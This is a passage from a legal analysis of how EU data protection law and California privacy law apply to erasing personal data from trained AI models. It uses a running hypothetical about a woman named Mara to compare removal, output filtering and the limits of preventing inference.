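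The draft is mostly about what happens before training. To comply with the GDPR, a developer might exclude websites that structurally contain certain types of data, or whose operators clearly oppose scraping. A patients' forum is an obvious candidate. Excluding it would protect Mara without anyone having to make a request. Eva's post would remain online, but a chatbot could no longer pass on what she had learned about living with the disease.

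Some sensitive data will get through any filter. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice accepted that a search engine can't check every page for sensitive data in advance. The EDPB considers that similar reasoning may apply to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, provided the developer takes measures to avoid collecting and disseminating such data. According to Hengesbaugh, such measures include deleting sensitive data from datasets immediately after collection and, later, filtering outputs and restricting prompts.

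*Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Privacy World, objects that the Court was flexible because a search engine can delist a page for a particular person on request. The draft accepts that developers can't currently truly delete personal data from a trained model, so they can only filter its output. The post argues that such filters do not reduce the interference with people's rights, because the data stay in the parameters.

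This is a strong objection to treating a filter as erasure, but a less convincing one to giving filters any weight. The law also has to balance the developer's interests against the harm to Mara. Even though a filter removes nothing, it reduces that harm if it stops the neighbour from learning where she lives.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) matters more than most regulators because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes its dealings with companies about AI between 2021 and 2025, which took place through voluntary engagement rather than formal inquiries, and mostly before launch. The report's observations on AI have no separate heading for erasure, though they have one each for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and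 automated decisions.

On 4 December 2026, the DPC (2026) took a firmer position on third-party data, stating that training AI models on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies had planned to train on messages that their AI agents could reach through a user's email or messaging account. If Jonas had connected such an agent to his email, Mara's letters to him could have entered the training data without her knowledge. The companies have now committed not to train on private communications. This commitment protects Mara in a way that erasure can't, because she would not have known there was anything to erase. It does not affect what Jonas posts publicly.

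### Changes that are not yet law

The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR itself, in a set of proposals called the Digital Omnibus. The provisions on the AI Act became law separately in July 2026, but those on data protection have not. On 21 October, the member states agreed on their negotiating position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and the two sides must then agree on a text.

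Under the member states' version, the GDPR would explicitly allow developers to rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. People would have a right to object regardless of the developer's legal basis. These changes would strengthen Mara's best ground for erasure but make it harder for her to argue that the training was unlawful from the start.

The most important change for Mara concerns sensitive data. The Commission's original proposal, as quoted by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), would require a developer that finds sensitive data in its datasets or model to remove them. If removal required "disproportionate effort", the developer would instead have to keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. Out-Law News quotes the Commission's explanation, which mentions memorised data whose removal would require re-engineering the model. The member states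 have kept a similar rule.

The law would then accept suppression instead of removal, at least for sensitive data that ended up in a model by accident. A developer could leave Eva's illness in the parameters and filter it out of the answers. This would be a reasonable compromise for a chatbot that the developer runs itself, but not for a model with published parameters, which users can run without the filter.

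White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected a change to the definition of personal data. Cornelißen explains that they would instead add that pseudonymised data are not personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people in them. A developer might then buy posts from Eva's forum with the names replaced and treat them as anonymous. That would be risky if the developer also had her other writing, because language models can sometimes link a pseudonymous account to its owner, as Lermen and colleagues have shown. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper by the law professor Douwe Korff, who warns that attempts to revive the rejected definition continue.

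### California

California's privacy act protects only state residents, so suppose that Mara lives in Sacramento instead of Gothenburg. She could ask a business to delete personal information that it had collected *from* her. That covers whatever she has typed into the developer's chatbot, but not Jonas's posts or Eva's post, which the developer collected from Jonas's page and the forum.

Even Mara's own blog is probably outside the act, because the act's definition of personal information excludes publicly available information. That includes anything a business reasonably believes the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public, such as a public blog. It also includes information from someone the consumer disclosed it to without restricting the audience. If Mara told Jonas about her move and did not ask him to keep it to himself, his post about it is probably public information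 too. If she told him in confidence, the post could contain her personal information, but she still couldn't require the developer to delete it, because the developer did not collect it from her.

In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that consumers' right to know what information a business holds about them extends to some inferences. Under the opinion, a business must disclose an inference if it drew the inference from personal information of the kinds the act lists and used it to create a profile of the consumer, whether the underlying information came from the consumer, a data broker or a public source. An insurer that had recorded "possible Huntington's carrier" in a profile of Mara might therefore have to tell her, unless another law governed the record. But she probably couldn't have the inference deleted, because the right to delete covers only information collected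 from the consumer, and the insurer generated the inference itself.

AB 1008, a California law that took effect in 2025, addresses models more directly than EU law does. It states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. A developer therefore can't argue that a model falls outside the act simply because it consists of numbers. If Mara told a chatbot her phone number, and a model the developer trained on the conversation could output it, she would have a good argument that her deletion request covered the model. But AB 1008 did not change whose information she can have deleted, so she has no more right to have Jonas's public posts removed from a model that repeats them than to have the posts themselves deleted.

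California's Delete Act of 2023 requires data brokers to delete personal information on request, with some exceptions, even if it came from someone else. Data brokers are businesses that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Residents can use a state website to send one deletion request to every registered broker. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days and delete the information they hold about those people. They must also keep deleting any new information they acquire about them.

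This could stop a broker from selling Mara's details to a developer for the next model. It would not apply to a developer that scrapes public web pages and is not a data broker, and it also excludes public information.

| | EU | California, if Mara lived there |
|---|---|---|
| Her blog | Her personal data, which she can ask the developer to erase | Probably outside the act, because it is public |
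| What she types into the developer's chatbot | Her personal data, which she can ask the developer to erase | Covered by the right to delete |
| Jonas's posts about her | Her personal data, subject to freedom of expression | Not covered, because the developer did not collect them from her |
| Eva's post | Possibly her personal data, if the developer can connect it with her | Not covered |
| Data about similar people | Not her personal data | Not covered |

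### What developers do with existing models

A common response to an erasure request is to delete the person's data from storage, exclude them from future training and leave existing models as they are. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota defends this approach from experience as a product manager at Microsoft. Part of the argument is that a developer can reliably leave Mara's blog out of the next model, and an auditor can check that it did, while nobody can yet guarantee the result of unlearning.

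Kota argues that retraining would do little for a person's privacy if the original training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and evaluation has shown that the model does not memorise or leak data. In that case, Kota reasons, the person's influence is already spread very thinly across billions of parameters. If any condition fails, Kota says the developer should consider a planned update of the model.

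This is a fair account of what retraining without Mara's blog would achieve, and it is consistent with the finding that most documents leave only weak traces. But the third condition is hard to meet, because current tests can't show that a model holds nothing about a particular person. Kota's conditions also depend on the original training having been lawful, which many complainants dispute.

The GDPR also requires erasure "without undue delay", and an organisation normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, or up to three if the request is complex. If the existing model contains Mara's personal data, replacing it a year later is unlikely to count as prompt erasure. If it does not, the developer has nothing to erase from it and Kota's approach is sufficient.

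Regulators and scholars disagree about whether the cost of retraining excuses a developer. Grasshoff and colleagues quote the French regulator, which notes that retraining is very expensive and concludes that "the request for erasure may in principle be rejected". But they also cite Juliussen and co-authors, who argue that people are entitled to full retraining because it is the only method with a proven guarantee.

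A company that receives thousands of erasure requests a year could not retrain its model for each one, and the GDPR recognises a company's freedom to do business. But if cost were always an excuse, a developer could escape the right to erasure by building a model that is expensive to change. Regulators could avoid both problems by requiring developers to group requests and remove the data each time they train a new model, within a fixed maximum delay.

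A developer might also say that it can't find Mara in the model. The GDPR does not require an organisation to collect extra information just to identify someone. The French regulator accepts that developers usually can't identify a particular person inside a model today, and Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this could become a loophole. This excuse is weak if the model answers questions that name her.

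Kota writes that no enforcement action has tested whether a company may keep its existing models after an erasure request. In a related case in May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court was ruling on an urgent application made before the training began, so it did not decide what Meta would have to remove from a finished model. The noyb complaints about OpenAI are still undecided. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models because of how they obtained the data, not because one person asked for erasure.

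### What each kind of forgetting would have to achieve

| Aim | What EU law would require | What California law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Erasing the blog and any of Jonas's posts about Mara that no exception protects from the datasets, and from the model if it contains personal data and the effort is proportionate | Deleting non-public information that the business collected from Mara, including from a model that can output it |
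| Suppression | Keeping data about Mara out of answers, as a safeguard or a fallback where removal is disproportionate | Nothing for facts from public pages or other people, since the right is to deletion |
| Making facts impossible to infer | Breaking links between data that relate to Mara, but not removing general knowledge or data about strangers | Nothing beyond disclosing inferences that a business has used to profile her |

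Removing only Mara's own data would not satisfy the GDPR, because Jonas's posts also relate to her. California law would often not require a developer to remove even her blog, since she published it herself. A model retrained without the blog would give the neighbour the same answer whether Mara lived in Gothenburg or Sacramento.

Suppression has the least certain legal status. If Hamburg's view is right, a working filter deals with the personal data in a chatbot's output, and the developer need only clean up its datasets. If the EDPB's view is right, the filter leaves personal data in the model, and Mara can ask why the developer has not removed them. The Digital Omnibus would settle this only for sensitive data, in favour of filters. Oddly, a developer would then have explicit permission to hide Mara's risk of Huntington's disease but not her address.

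Neither law fully prevents others from inferring facts about Mara. EU law comes closer, because a developer may have to erase the text that connects her with Eva, and an insurer needs its own legal basis to infer anything about her health. But no erasure request covers the genetics textbook that lets a model work out Mara's risk from her mother's illness.
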